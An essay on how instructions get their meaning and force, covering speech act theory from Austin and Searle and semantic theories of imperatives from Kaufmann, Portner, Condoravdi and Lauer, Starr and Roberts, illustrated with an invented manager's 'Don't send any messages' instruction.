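# The Meaning of Instructions: Words, Force and Context

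## What is said, what is done in saying it, and what follows

A person who gives an instruction tells someone what to do or not to do, and expects them to act on it. Recipes, office emails, parade-ground commands and statutes all give instructions. Philosophers of language, linguists and legal scholars disagree about what fixes the meaning of an instruction. The question arises because two people can understand every word of an instruction and still differ over what would count as following it.

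In an invented case, a manager asks an assistant to search an office chat channel for customer comments and adds, "Don't send any messages." The assistant finds the comments and starts typing a reply to the manager, then stops, because a reply is a message. Or suppose the assistant smells smoke during the search, and posting in the channel is the quickest way to raise the alarm. Or suppose the search is over, and the next month the assistant wants to post in the same channel about a broken printer. Did the manager forbid any of these messages?

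Most people would probably answer no each time, without much thought. It is harder to say why, because the manager said "any", and the reply, the alarm and the note about the printer would all be messages. Each case also puts in doubt something different that the manager didn't specify in those four words. With the reply, it is which recipients the ban covers. With the smoke, it is whether the ban has exceptions, and with the printer, how long the ban lasts.

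### Three layers in one utterance

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's lectures on how people act by speaking. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker may perform with a single utterance.

The *locutionary act* is the act of saying something with a more or less definite sense and reference. In Austin's analysis, a speaker makes noises, the noises are words of a language in grammatical order, and the speaker uses those words to mean and refer to something. A monkey that happens to make a noise just like "go" has not uttered the word. The difference between uttering words and using them with a meaning shows up in how people report speech. A listener who knew no English could report the words by mimicry, as in "He said 'Get out'", but would have to understand them to report what the speaker said with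 them, as in "He told me to get out". If part of the meaning is unclear, the reporter can put that part back in quotation marks. Austin's example is a man told to go to the "minister" without being told which one. The assistant could likewise complain, "The manager told me not to send any 'messages', but never said what counts as one."

The *illocutionary act* is what the speaker does in saying something, such as ordering, requesting, advising, warning or permitting. *Illocutionary force* is Austin's term for the feature that makes an utterance, say, an order rather than advice. A listener can understand the locutionary act without knowing the force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat.

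The last kind is the *perlocutionary act*, which consists in bringing something about by speaking, such as persuading people, alarming them or getting them to stop. Austin offers a rough test for telling it apart from an illocutionary act. Saying "I warn you that" something is so can be enough to warn people, but "I alarm you that" doesn't work in the same way. In the office example, the manager told the assistant not to send any messages (locutionary) and, in doing so, perhaps ordered the assistant not to (illocutionary). By doing so, the manager may have kept the channel quiet or made the assistant too nervous to report back. Both effects are perlocutionary, though presumably the manager wanted only the quiet.

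Obedience is a consequence of an order, not part of it, so an order that everyone ignores is still an order. Austin contrasts "I ordered him and he obeyed", which reports two acts by two people, with "I got him to obey", which credits the whole result to the speaker and suggests some extra pressure. Austin did think that an illocutionary act needs one effect on the audience, which he called *uptake*, in which the listener grasps the meaning and force of the words. A speaker who shouts a warning at somebody out of earshot has only tried to warn them. Austin adds that a judge who heard what a speaker said should be able to decide which locutionary and illocutionary acts took place, but would have to find out what happened to the audience to decide which perlocutionary acts did.

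### Imperatives and directives

"Close the door" is an *imperative*, which is a grammatical form. A *directive* is the act of trying to get somebody to do something or refrain from it, or of telling them what they may or should do. People often use imperatives to issue directives, so the two are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody in a crowded subway says "You're standing on my foot". The sentence is grammatically a plain statement, but the speaker is most likely trying to get the other passenger to move. Somebody who writes "Get well soon" on a card uses an imperative but isn't directing anybody to do anything.

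An *instruction* here is a directive that the speaker expects the addressee to act on, whatever its grammatical form. The manager could have given much the same instruction by saying "I'd like the channel kept quiet." A *rule* is a standing instruction for many cases, and its author often never meets the people who have to apply it.

A speaker can also use the same imperative to give an order, advice or permission. In Austin's examples, "Shut it, do" is close to an order, "Shut it—I should" to advice, and "Shut it, if you like" to permission. The manager's sentence can be used in the same ways. "Don't send any messages, and I mean it" sounds like an order. "Don't send any messages, I wouldn't in your place" is advice, and "Don't send any messages if you'd rather not" gives the assistant permission not to send them.

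Austin thought the words of a bare imperative always leave its force uncertain. Listeners usually work out the force from other things, including tone of voice, gesture and the speaker's position. Austin illustrates the last with the remark "Coming from him, I took it as an order, not as a request." A speaker can leave less doubt by naming the act, as in "I order you not to send any messages."

Austin distinguishes explicitness, which makes the force of an utterance clearer, from precision, which makes clearer what the speaker is saying. Adding "I order you" makes an instruction more explicit but no more precise about what counts as a message, so it doesn't help the assistant decide whether a half-typed reply is one.

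In *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts*, Reiland (2024) holds that when a sentence is in the imperative mood, the locutionary act is telling somebody to do something, and the illocutionary act is ordering, requesting or the like. Reiland defends this division against the philosopher John Searle, who objected that telling somebody to do something is already an illocutionary act, though a very general one.

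### Compliance conditions

If the assistant says afterwards "No messages went out", the manager can check the log and answer "That's false", but that answer would make no sense as a reply to "Don't send any messages." An instruction can be foolish, unfair or impossible to carry out, and advice can be bad even when the adviser is sincere and entitled to give it, but none of these faults makes the instruction or advice false.

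Statements and instructions differ in what Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) calls *direction of fit*. A statement is supposed to match the world, whereas someone following an instruction is supposed to make the world match it. Searle illustrates this with an example from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose the man has bought pork chops, and both lists have "bacon" on them. The detective can correct his mistake by crossing out "bacon" and writing "pork chops". The shopper cannot correct his that way, because he would still be missing the bacon.

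Just as a statement has truth conditions, an instruction has *compliance conditions*, which are what would have to happen for it to count as carried out. Kit Fine builds a formal theory of imperatives on this idea in *Compliance and Command I* (2018), taking an imperative's meaning to be given by the actions that comply with it and the actions that contravene it. For the manager's sentence, the contravening actions seem easier to specify, because sending a message is what makes an action contravene it. The sentence's meaning then depends on whether the reply, the alarm and next month's note about the printer also contravene it.

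Prohibitions raise a separate difficulty. On one approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an imperative that the listener accepts goes onto the listener's "to do list". The assistant can cross off "search the channel" once it has done so, but it can never cross off "don't send messages" unless something other than the words supplies an end point. The end of the search is the obvious candidate only to someone who takes the second half of what the manager said to be part of the same errand as the first.

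Force matters here too. If the manager gave an order, an assistant who sends a message that contravenes it disobeys. If the manager gave advice, the assistant who sends the message has ignored it, which people are generally free to do at their own risk. If the manager was only letting the assistant off a chore, the assistant breaches nothing by sending a message. The idea of compliance therefore fits permission rather badly, because people can use a permission or leave it unused, but it is hard to see how they could fail to carry it out.

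### Common ground

Speakers leave out a great deal because they expect their listeners to have it already. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines this background precisely. Something is *common ground* in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. Accepting is weaker than believing, so an assumption that people go along with only for the sake of argument can still be common ground.

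The extra layers of belief distinguish information that two people each have from information that each also knows the other has. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred to say that she will be in town tomorrow, then emails Barney separately to say the same. Both men now have the information, but neither knows that the other has it, so Fred can't say "Shall we meet her at the station?" to Barney and expect him to know who "her" is. If Betty had sent one email to both of them, Fred could expect Barney to understand.

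Nobody works through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. In his encyclopedia article *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) calculates that storing only the first four levels would take 30 separate propositions for two people and over 11,000 for a group of ten. He finds another version, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, more plausible as psychology. It replaces the series with a shared basis, such as Betty's joint email. Each man has seen the email and can tell from it that Betty is coming and that the other man has seen it too.

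Clark also distinguishes common ground that people build by doing things together from common ground that comes with belonging to the same community. The assistant may know from earlier searches that this manager always wants a written summary. Any two people in the building, even if they have never met, can take for granted that a fire matters more than a quiet chat channel.

People can also be wrong about which assumptions they share. Stalnaker imagines Alice asking Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" Bob can see that Alice mistakenly takes it as common ground that the baby is a boy, so he can correct her or let it pass. A mismatch can also go unnoticed, with everyone believing they share the same assumptions. Suppose the manager assumes that the assistant will write back with the results, while the assistant assumes that the manager will come by the desk to ask for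 them. Neither has a reason to raise the matter, so the manager waits for a message that the assistant thinks the manager has forbidden.

### Two questions about one sentence

Anyone interpreting "Don't send any messages" has to work out what kind of act the manager performed and what would count as complying with it. Austin points out in a footnote that either question can be settled while the other remains open. People may agree on a speaker's words, and on what the speaker meant and referred to by them, and still disagree about whether the speaker gave an order, made a threat or merely offered advice. They may also agree that it was an order but be unsure what the speaker was ordering. The assistant with the half-typed reply could well be in this second position, certain that the manager gave an order but unsure what it covers.

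The main accounts of what fixes the meaning of an instruction differ partly in which of these questions they address. On the strictest account, the sentence alone fixes the meaning, so a reply to the manager counts as a message and is forbidden, even if nobody wanted that. Philosophers closer to Austin look to convention, the manager's authority over the assistant, and the assistant's recognition of what the manager is doing. These bear more on whether the manager gave an order than on what the order covered. Followers of the philosopher Paul Grice ask what the manager intended the assistant to recognise, and a manager who wanted the results can hardly have intended to ban reporting them. Another account appeals to the shared background, which the manager relied on in not mentioning fires. Lawyers reading a standing rule often ask what it is for, and if this instruction was meant to keep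 the search from disturbing anyone, a note about the printer next month does not defeat that purpose. Some writers doubt that any one of these always decides the matter. The legal scholar Richard Fallon, for instance, lists several things that lawyers call the meaning of a law, and if the same holds in the office, different things may settle the cases of the smoke and the printer.

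## The view that the sentence fixes what an instruction means

A visitor to a town asks a passer-by how to get to the hospital, and the passer-by says "Take the bus." The visitor knows nothing about this person's habits or wishes but understands the sentence at once. The visitor would also understand a sentence that nobody had ever said before, such as "Take the second bus after the one with the broken mirror." The natural explanation is that the visitor knows what the words mean and what the imperative form contributes, and combines the two. If words didn't carry a stable meaning from one conversation to the next, it is hard to see how people could follow recipes or assembly manuals written by strangers.

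Evidence also suggests that the imperative form has a meaning that no context can remove. The linguists Condoravdi and Lauer, in *Imperatives*, point out that people can never use an imperative to make a promise or a claim. "Be at the airport at noon!" cannot mean "I promise that you will be at the airport at noon", even if the speaker plans to drive the listener there. Because this limit holds whatever the speaker wants, it looks like a rule of the language. The linguist Magdalena Kaufmann, in *Imperative clauses*, adds that imperatives have much the same range of uses in German, Japanese, Korean and Bulgarian, which suggests that the uses share a core meaning.

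It is harder to say what that core is. The core can't be truth conditions, because nobody answers "Take the bus" with "That's true." Compliance conditions aren't enough either, because a list of the actions that would carry out an instruction doesn't explain why saying the sentence should direct anybody to do them. The logician Richard Montague once suggested something like compliance conditions in a footnote. Another old idea, that "Take the bus" means "I order you to take the bus", is too specific, because the passer-by isn't giving an order.

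Kaufmann lists four things that a speaker normally conveys in giving an order:

- The speaker wants the listener to do the thing.
- The speaker thinks the listener can do it.
- The speaker thinks the listener might not do it otherwise.
- The speaker expects the listener to try.

No item on the list is present in every use of the imperative. The passer-by may not care how the visitor travels, and someone who writes "Get well soon" doesn't expect the patient to recover by trying.

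Advice in the imperative doesn't seem to be an order used indirectly, so a theory of the imperative has to cover both orders and advice. People use the question "Can you pass the salt?" indirectly to make a request, and one could argue that orders are the basic use of the imperative and the rest are indirect in the same way. Kaufmann (2019), in *Imperatives*, tests this by looking at how people report what was said. A parent who answers a child's request for chocolate with "Finish your pasta" can later say "I refused by ordering him to finish his pasta." But it would be bizarre to report the passer-by's remark as "She advised him to take the bus by ordering him to take it."

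### Four theories of "Take the bus"

According to the linguist Paul Portner, people in a conversation keep track of a common ground of shared information, a shared set of open questions, and a to-do list for each person. Statements add to the common ground, questions to the open questions, and imperatives to the to-do lists. As Kaufmann describes the theory, "Take the bus" denotes the property of taking the bus, which only the person addressed can have. When the passer-by says it, the property goes on the visitor's list. Everyone in the conversation then counts the visitor's actions as rational and cooperative to the extent that they tend to complete the items on the list. To tell an order from advice, Portner divides the list into separate sections for duties, the listener's goals and the listener's desires.

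Condoravdi and Lauer object that Portner's principle treats every section of the to-do list alike. If a host says "Have a drink!", having a drink goes on the guest's list, and the guest is then committed to doing it, thirsty or not. A defender can reply that the host only proposes an item, which the guest can turn down. But people can accept advice without committing themselves to act on it, so the same problem arises when a proposal is accepted.

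Kaufmann's own theory is that "Take the bus" does express a proposition, roughly that the visitor should take the bus. Linguists commonly analyse "should" in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. Context supplies the worlds under consideration and a standard for ranking them. The proposition is true if and only if the visitor takes the bus in all the highest-ranked worlds. If the standard is the visitor's goal of reaching the hospital, the passer-by is giving advice. If the standard is what the speaker commands, the same sentence is an order.

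People can also use "You should take the bus" just to report what a guidebook recommends, but they can't use the imperative that way. Kaufmann therefore adds *presuppositions*, conditions that must hold for a speaker to use the imperative properly. The speaker must count as knowing perfectly what the standard requires, and must regard it as open whether the visitor will take the bus. The visitor must also face a choice that the imperative answers, and everyone must accept the standard as the right one for making that choice. If there is no choice to make, as with "Get well soon", the speaker's wishes are the standard. Kaufmann argues that when these conditions hold, the speaker can't be merely describing what somebody should do.

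Condoravdi and Lauer focus on the speaker instead. On their theory, saying "Take the bus" publicly commits the passer-by to an *effective preference* that the visitor take the bus. People have conflicting desires, duties and inclinations, which they must combine into a single consistent ranking before they can act. Their effective preferences are the ones at the top. A speaker who takes on the commitment has to act as though the preference were real. Condoravdi and Lauer add that the speaker must think it possible and desirable that nothing more is needed from the speaker, which is why an imperative can't be a promise.

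Wishes provide the best evidence for the view that an imperative expresses what the speaker wants after weighing everything up. Somebody can sensibly say "I want it to rain tomorrow so the picnic gets cancelled, but I also want it to stay dry so I can go hiking." The same person can't say "Please rain tomorrow! Please don't rain tomorrow!" without seeming to waver. Nobody can obey either sentence, so we can't explain the clash as we might with orders, by saying that it is pointless to demand two incompatible things. The clash makes sense if each imperative expresses the speaker's overall preference.

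The passer-by is a harder case for them because he may have no preference about the visitor's travel. Condoravdi and Lauer suggest that people who don't care adopt the other person's goal by default and rank it below everything else they want. The passer-by then has a very weak preference that the visitor reach the hospital, and doesn't have to do anything to bring it about. This is possible, but it is an extra assumption about how people cooperate, not part of what the imperative means.

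The philosopher William Starr (2020), in *A preference semantics for imperatives*, argues that the sentence's meaning is the change it makes to the preferences that speaker and listener jointly assume for the purposes of their conversation, rather than a property or a proposition. Let *a* be the set of live possibilities in which the visitor takes the bus, and *b* the set of those in which the visitor doesn't. If *r* is the existing set of preferences, "Take the bus" turns it into *r* ∪ {⟨*a*, *b*⟩}, which is the old set plus a preference for *a* over *b*. Adding "Don't take the bus" would also put *b* over *a*, and nobody can choose on the basis of circular preferences. If both people already know that no buses are running, *a* is empty, and the speaker is recommending the impossible. Starr uses the same explanation for what is wrong with saying that unicorns have never existed and then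 demanding one.

Starr thinks that sentences of mixed type make this approach unavoidable for anyone who denies that imperatives describe the world. Two people at a book sale have picked six books and can afford five. One says "Put back *Waverly* or I'll put back *Naked Lunch*", which joins an imperative to a statement. If the sentence supplied only a content, and a separate rule of conversation determined what to do with it, that rule would have to work through the sentence piece by piece, following its grammar, which is what a theory of meaning does.

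### A later synthesis

The linguist Craige Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, disagrees about the book sale. All of the good examples of this kind lay out a joint plan, and in Roberts's view "and" and "or" connect moves in a conversation. Roberts imagines someone explaining a shopping trip to a roommate over several sentences, noticing that the roommate looks overwhelmed, and starting again with "Or stay home and finish your work here." That "or" sets aside everything said so far, which no grammar of single sentences could explain. This account seems reasonable for the shopping trip, but it is less clear whether it also covers an "or" inside one short sentence.

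Roberts's own theory takes the property from Portner and the ranking of possibilities from Kaufmann, but drops the "should". An imperative has *realization conditions*, the conditions the world would have to come to meet for the listener to carry it out. For "Take the bus", the condition is that the visitor goes on to take the bus in every applicable circumstance. A circumstance is applicable if it lies in the actual future, taking the bus is feasible in it, and doing so would serve the visitor's goals at that time better than not doing so. Any sense that the visitor ought to take the bus arises only afterwards, when the visitor accepts the direction and adds it to a set of goals.

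One piece of evidence for leaving out "should" is that "Unfortunately, you must go to bed!" is fine, whereas "Unfortunately, go to bed!" is not. Negation provides further evidence. If the imperative contained a hidden word for obligation, one would expect "not" to be able to cancel it, as in "You needn't go out", which means that there is no obligation to go out. But "Don't go out!" can never mean this.

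The goals in Roberts's theory can also lapse. A mother says "Go visit Aunt Agatha!" because she wants Agatha to have some company. Her child, waiting at the airport, thinks of buying Agatha a plane ticket to come and stay instead. There is then no reason for the trip, and Roberts thinks the child can cancel the trip with a clear conscience. Presumably the visitor can likewise skip the bus if somebody offers a lift to the hospital.

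### Five uses of the imperative

The table compares the five theories on five uses. "Direct" means the core meaning and the plain facts of the situation are enough to explain the use. "Context" means the explanation also depends on an assumption about the people involved or what they are doing.

| Use | To-do list (Portner) | "Should" proposition (Kaufmann) | Speaker's commitment (Condoravdi and Lauer) | Shared preferences (Starr) | Realization conditions (Roberts) |
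|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command: "Take the bus!" | Direct: a duty on the list | Direct: best by the speaker's orders | Direct for the preference; context for the duty | Direct for the preference; context for the force | Direct for the proposed goal; context for the authority |
| Advice: "Take the bus" | Context: a separate section for the listener's goals | Direct: best for the listener's goal | Context: the speaker adopts the listener's goal | Context | Direct for the proposed goal; context for its being advice |
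| Permission: "Have a biscuit" | Context: a clash with an earlier instruction | Context: the listener already wants one | Context: an unspoken "if you like" | Context | Context: the roles of host and guest |
| Wish: "Get well soon" | Poor fit: nothing for the listener to do | Context: a back-up condition for cases without a choice | Direct, where the listener has no control | Context | Set aside |
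| Concession: "OK, go to the silly party" | Context: as for permission | Context, with difficulty | Direct, once the speaker's preference has changed | Context | Context |

Permission is hard for all of them to explain. Portner proposes that "Have a biscuit" conflicts with something already on the list, such as an instruction not to eat between meals, which leaves the listener free to choose. But real pairs of conflicting imperatives don't sound like a choice. Kaufmann observes that "You may leave through the back door, and you may leave through the front door" offers the listener a choice, while "Leave through the back door, and leave through the front door" is confusing.

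Kaufmann's explanation is that the speaker assumes the listener wants a biscuit and is only waiting for permission. Saying that having one best fits the listener's own wishes then either reveals that it was already allowed or makes it allowed. The linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou object that people don't make invitations with words of necessity such as "must", so if the imperative contained such a word, it ought to be equally bad at inviting. Kaufmann concedes this for "must" but thinks "You should have a cookie!" may well pass as an invitation. That sounds right for a keen host, but it makes the theory depend on a fine distinction between "must" and "should".

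Condoravdi and Lauer take the offer to mean that if you want a biscuit, I want you to have one, with the condition left unspoken. Roberts discusses a similar case, in which a hostess offers a guest a freshly baked cookie. The guest can take her words as an invitation because both know that guests eat only what their hosts offer, that most people like cookies and that neither should impose on the other. Roberts notes that a polite guest may still feel obliged to eat one. If so, the obligation comes from manners rather than grammar.

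Concessions are the strongest case for Condoravdi and Lauer's theory. A parent who says "OK, go to the silly party" has given in without starting to like the idea. On their theory, the parent's effective preference has changed, but the old dislike remains. This fits what the parent can say next. The parent can add "I didn't want you to" or "I wish you wouldn't", but "I don't want you to" would take the concession back. Condoravdi and Lauer say they know of no other account that captures this.

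Wishes are also evidence for Condoravdi and Lauer's account. "Please don't rain!" isn't addressed to anyone who could have a to-do list. Condoravdi and Lauer predict that an imperative can express a mere wish only if the listener has no control over the outcome, and that is what they find. Somebody seeing off a traveller may say "Have a good trip" and, in the same sentence, tell them to get plenty of work done on the way. The good trip is only a wish, but the second half nudges the traveller to work, since the traveller can decide whether to. Roberts leaves wishes out, arguing that some languages have a separate grammatical form for them and that English merely borrows the imperative. Greek speakers don't use imperatives for wishes, which gives the exclusion some support. But English speakers do, and a complete account of the English imperative would have to explain why English borrowed this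 form rather than another.

### Could an imperative be a lie?

If "Take the bus" expresses a proposition, it is strange that nobody ever calls it false. Kaufmann attributes this to the speaker's authority. The speaker counts as knowing perfectly what the standard requires, so the listener has nothing to dispute. Similarly, it is normally odd to answer "I'm hungry" with "That's not true."

Jary and Kissine, in *Imperatives as (non-)modals*, think this is probably the strongest theory of its type, but that it fails on this comparison. A listener can answer "I'm hungry" with "That's not true. You're lying." The listener accepts that the speaker knows the facts and denies only that the speaker is being honest. Kaufmann accepts that people can say this, but then it should also be possible to answer "Close the door!" in the same way, and it isn't.

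They argue that the example poses a dilemma for Kaufmann's theory, on which the listener comes to believe that the door should be closed partly by assuming that speakers don't say what they think is false. Speakers can abuse any norm of truthfulness, so if Kaufmann keeps the norm, some imperatives should be open to the charge of lying. If Kaufmann drops it, the listener has no reason to believe that the door should be closed.

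Kaufmann generally replies to objections from truth that "That's not true" is a test for assertions. It sounds wrong after an imperative because the speaker hasn't asserted anything, but the sentence may still express a proposition. In Kaufmann's account, the imperative's presuppositions prevent that proposition from being used as an assertion.

The point about the test is fair. I doubt it is enough, however—

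Jary and Kissine ask why we can challenge a speaker's honesty after "I'm hungry" but not after "Close the door!". The presuppositions concern the speaker's knowledge, not their honesty.

Condoravdi and Lauer can handle this problem more easily. On their theory, saying the sentence creates the commitment it is about, just as saying "I order you to take the bus" creates an order, so the speaker can't lie about having that commitment. They consider a speaker who sends a traveller to the southbound train to stop the traveller from following somebody. Kaufmann treats such advice as insincere. Condoravdi and Lauer reply that the speaker misleads the traveller about where the train goes, but doesn't lie about preferring that the traveller take it.

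### Ross's paradox

If "You posted the letter" is true, then "You posted the letter or burnt it" is also true, even if it would be odd to say. In 1941 the philosopher Alf Ross noticed that imperatives don't seem to work this way. Someone told "Post the letter" can't conclude "Post the letter or burn it", because the second instruction seems to allow burning the letter.

Whether "Post the letter" entails "Post the letter or burn it" depends on what an inference between imperatives should preserve. Every action that complies with the first instruction also complies with the second, so the inference is valid if it only has to preserve compliance. It is invalid if it has to preserve what the listener must do, since the first instruction requires posting the letter and the second doesn't. Kaufmann cites a similar example from the logician Chris Fox, "Jump out of the window, and land on the mattress."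 Anyone who does both has jumped out of the window, but a speaker willing to give the whole instruction may be unwilling to give only the first half.

The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that Ross's inference is valid and merely odd to draw. This is plausible for statements. Someone who says "The prize is in the garden or in the attic" suggests that they don't know which, but they can cancel the suggestion by adding "I know where it is, because I hid it, but I won't tell you." Perhaps the permission to burn the letter is a suggestion of the same sort.

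Starr argues that Hare's reply isn't available to people who deny that imperatives describe the world. The suggestion about the prize arises because speakers should be as informative as they can, and on this view imperatives don't inform. The obvious substitute is that speakers should be as specific as they can about what the listener has to do. But if specificity is what makes an imperative good, a good inference should preserve it, and Ross's inference doesn't. This argument leaves Hare's reply available to people who think that imperatives express propositions. Kaufmann instead holds that adding an alternative with "or" is invalid even for statements, and that imperatives with "or" don't always offer a free choice.

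Starr's own reply is that the choice is part of the instruction's meaning. "Post the letter or burn it" splits the shared preferences into two competing sets, one that favours posting and one that favours burning, and the listener can act on either. If one instruction follows from another, a listener who has accepted the first should change nothing by accepting the second. But accepting "Post the letter or burn it" after "Post the letter" adds a rival set of preferences, so it doesn't follow. The same idea explains why a child told "Take out the trash or wash the dishes" has to wash the dishes if the bin is already empty. The set that favours taking out the trash has become impossible to act on.

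In its simplest form, this reply also blocks the step from "Eat apples and bananas" to "Eat apples", which most people would accept. Starr offers a stronger definition that allows this step, but it also allows Ross's inference on the reading where a single imperative covers the whole phrase "post or burn". Blocking the inference on that reading requires a further change to the meaning of "or". Roberts reports that there is still no consensus about the paradox.

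### What the theories leave open

These theorists mostly don't claim that the sentence fixes the force of an instruction. Roberts gives the example of a tenant who asks "What are Mrs. Johnson's demands?" and is told "Pay your rent by Monday, and keep your bicycle out of the hallway." The person answering uses two imperatives but is only passing on what the landlady wants. Starr likewise leaves force to intentions, social facts and context. Condoravdi and Lauer hold that an imperative creates an obligation only if the speaker has authority over the listener, and the words don't determine whether the speaker has it.

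They do claim to settle which kinds of act an imperative can perform, which instructions clash, and how the meaning of a complex instruction depends on its parts. They can explain why "Don't send any messages" conflicts with "Send a message" and can't be a promise. But they take the meaning of "message" as given, so they can't determine whether a reply to the manager counts as one. Judges who read statutes by their wording, known as textualists, have to answer such questions too.

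Roberts comes closest to addressing the smoke and the printer. Roberts remarks that a teacher who tells a pupil to finish their homework doesn't expect it in all circumstances, because both of them rank staying alive above homework. By the same reasoning, raising the alarm would fall outside the circumstances in which the manager's ban applies, and the ban would lapse once it had served its purpose. The sentence's meaning leaves these goals and priorities to be filled in, so the assistant has to get them from what the manager wants and what the two of them take for granted. So even the linguists who make the best case for stable sentence meaning give little support to the strict view that the words alone forbid the reply, the alarm and the note about the printer.

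## The view that force comes from convention, standing and recognition

A police officer at a gas leak says to a bystander, "I order you to leave." A second bystander then says the same thing to the officer. Both use the sentence with its ordinary meaning and both may be serious, but only the officer has given an order. For Austin, this is because ordering is a social act, much like appointing somebody to a post. No choice of words can guarantee an order, because ordering also requires a suitable speaker, a procedure that people accept, and a listener who understands what the speaker is doing.

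### Austin's conditions

Austin listed conditions for acts of this kind. There has to be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances. The people and circumstances in each case have to be right for that procedure, and everyone taking part has to go through it correctly and completely. If the procedure is for people with particular thoughts or intentions, they should have them and behave accordingly afterwards.

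Insincerity is a less serious fault than the others because the act still takes effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with no authority stands in front of a famous liner and says "I declare this ship the *Noam Chomsky*." The ship isn't named, and Austin calls such a failure a *misfire*. Someone who promises to come to lunch without meaning to come has still made a promise, and Austin calls this an *abuse*. The second bystander's order misfires. An officer who privately thinks the evacuation is pointless may be giving an insincere order, but the bystander still has to leave.

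Uptake, or the listener's understanding, is a more controversial requirement. In *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, Strawson (1964) reports an objection from Professor Hart that a man can make a bequest even if nobody ever reads his will. Strawson concludes that speakers normally aim at uptake but some acts succeed without it.

The philosopher William Alston goes further, noting that if a bather calls out for a towel and nobody hears, it seems natural for the bather to say later, "I asked you to bring me a towel." McDonald (2020), in *Your word against mine*, replies that the bather is probably reporting only a locutionary act, which leaves open whether a request took place. Orders don't settle the matter either. A bystander who never heard the officer doesn't seem to have disobeyed, but that may be because she has a good excuse, not because no order was given.

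A successful order changes what somebody is obliged to do. Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, compares orders with promises because both can create a new "ought". People can also cancel the obligations they create. If an officer orders a bystander to leave and then withdraws the order, the bystander may stay. The Encyclopedia credits the philosopher Marina Sbisà with the observation that people can take back claims and promises, but not punches.

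### Orders, requests and advice

In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle worked out conditions for particular kinds of act. The table gives simplified versions of three of them.

| Condition | Request | Order | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Something the listener will do | Something the listener will do | Something the listener will do |
| Background | The listener can do it, and isn't obviously going to do it anyway | As for a request, and the speaker has authority over the listener | The speaker has reason to think it will benefit the listener, who isn't obviously going to do it anyway |
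| Sincerity | The speaker wants it done | The speaker wants it done | The speaker believes it will benefit the listener |
| What the utterance counts as | An attempt to get the listener to do it | An attempt to get the listener to do it in virtue of the speaker's authority | An assurance that it is in the listener's interest |

Knowing whose interests the manager has in mind helps an assistant classify "Don't send any messages". The subject matter doesn't help, because all three acts concern what the assistant will do. If the manager doesn't mind about the messages but knows that the last person who sent one got into trouble, the instruction is advice. Searle thought that advising somebody is more like telling them what is best for them than like trying to get them to act.

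If the manager wants the channel quiet, whether this is a request or an order depends on the manager's authority. *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* gives the example of a general who asks a private to clean up the room, which is in all likelihood an order, whereas a private who asks the general to do the same is making a request or a suggestion.

Having authority isn't enough to make what a manager says an order, because managers also ask for favours. The manager has to be relying on that authority when speaking. The authority also has limits. This manager can presumably forbid messages to customers but can't forbid the assistant to text a friend in the evening. So the speaker's standing can sometimes help settle what an instruction covers, as well as whether it is an order.

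Searle later wrote, in a passage that McDonald quotes, that ordering someone to do something commits the speaker to believing that the listener can do it, wanting it done, and permitting it. If the manager has also ordered the assistant to report back by noon, and the chat channel is the only way to do so, the manager can't consistently forbid the report.

### Does force add anything to meaning?

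Austin's account assumes that we can separate what a speaker says from the force of saying it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied in 1964 that force was anything beyond meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the meaning of "I promise to read that novel" already guarantees that it is a promise. If a speaker promises by saying "I will read that novel", the promise is implicit in the sentence's meaning. By the same reasoning, "I order you to leave" is an order because of what it means, and "Leave" can be an order implicitly.

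The Encyclopedia counters with the example of a sleeper who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" and has promised nothing. The sentence is designed for making promises, but it makes one only if the speaker is serious and the circumstances are right. Cohen could perhaps dismiss the sleeper, but the second bystander at the gas leak is harder to dismiss, because that bystander is awake, serious and speaking literally, yet still cannot give the officer an order.

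In 1968 Searle made a more careful version of the argument, limited to serious and literal utterances. His main objection, however, was to Austin's use of sentences like "He told me to get out" to report locutionary acts. He argued that "told me to" is a general term that covers ordering, commanding, requesting, urging and advising, so the report already gives the rough force of the utterance. Searle concluded that "no sentence is completely force-neutral", and that a locutionary act performed with a whole sentence is already an illocutionary act.

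Searle replaced the locutionary act with the act of merely expressing a proposition. He wrote the full speech act as F(*p*), where *p* is the proposition and F is its force. "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" share the proposition that the door is shut. A speaker uses the first sentence to assert it, the second to ask whether it is true, and the third to tell the listener to make it true.

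Reiland agrees with Searle that saying something is more than expressing a proposition. Somebody who says "It's raining or it's snowing" expresses the proposition that it's raining as part of a longer proposition, but doesn't say that it's raining. To say something is to present it as true, and to tell somebody to do something is to present the action as one to be performed. Reiland calls this *representational force*. Illocutionary force is the significance an utterance has between people, such as putting someone under an obligation. Searle's objection works only if representational force is the same as illocutionary force or can't occur without it.

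There is good reason to think that locutionary and illocutionary acts differ. Somebody who imagines that it's raining represents the world as being a certain way, but doesn't need an audience. An actor who says "Sleep!" on stage presents sleeping as something to be done, but orders nobody to do it. Kissine (2008), in *Locutionary, Illocutionary, Perlocutionary*, thinks irony is the main reason for keeping the locutionary layer. A listener has to understand that the speaker said "This paper is excellent" before working out that the speaker didn't mean it. Kissine also raises the possibility that "Get well soon" is only a locutionary act, which would explain how an imperative can fail to direct anybody.

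Reiland's reply clears Austin of contradicting himself, but it doesn't prove that the two kinds of force are independent. Perhaps people can present an action as "to be performed" only because they already have practices of ordering and requesting. Reiland says nobody has yet argued for this, but doesn't rule it out.

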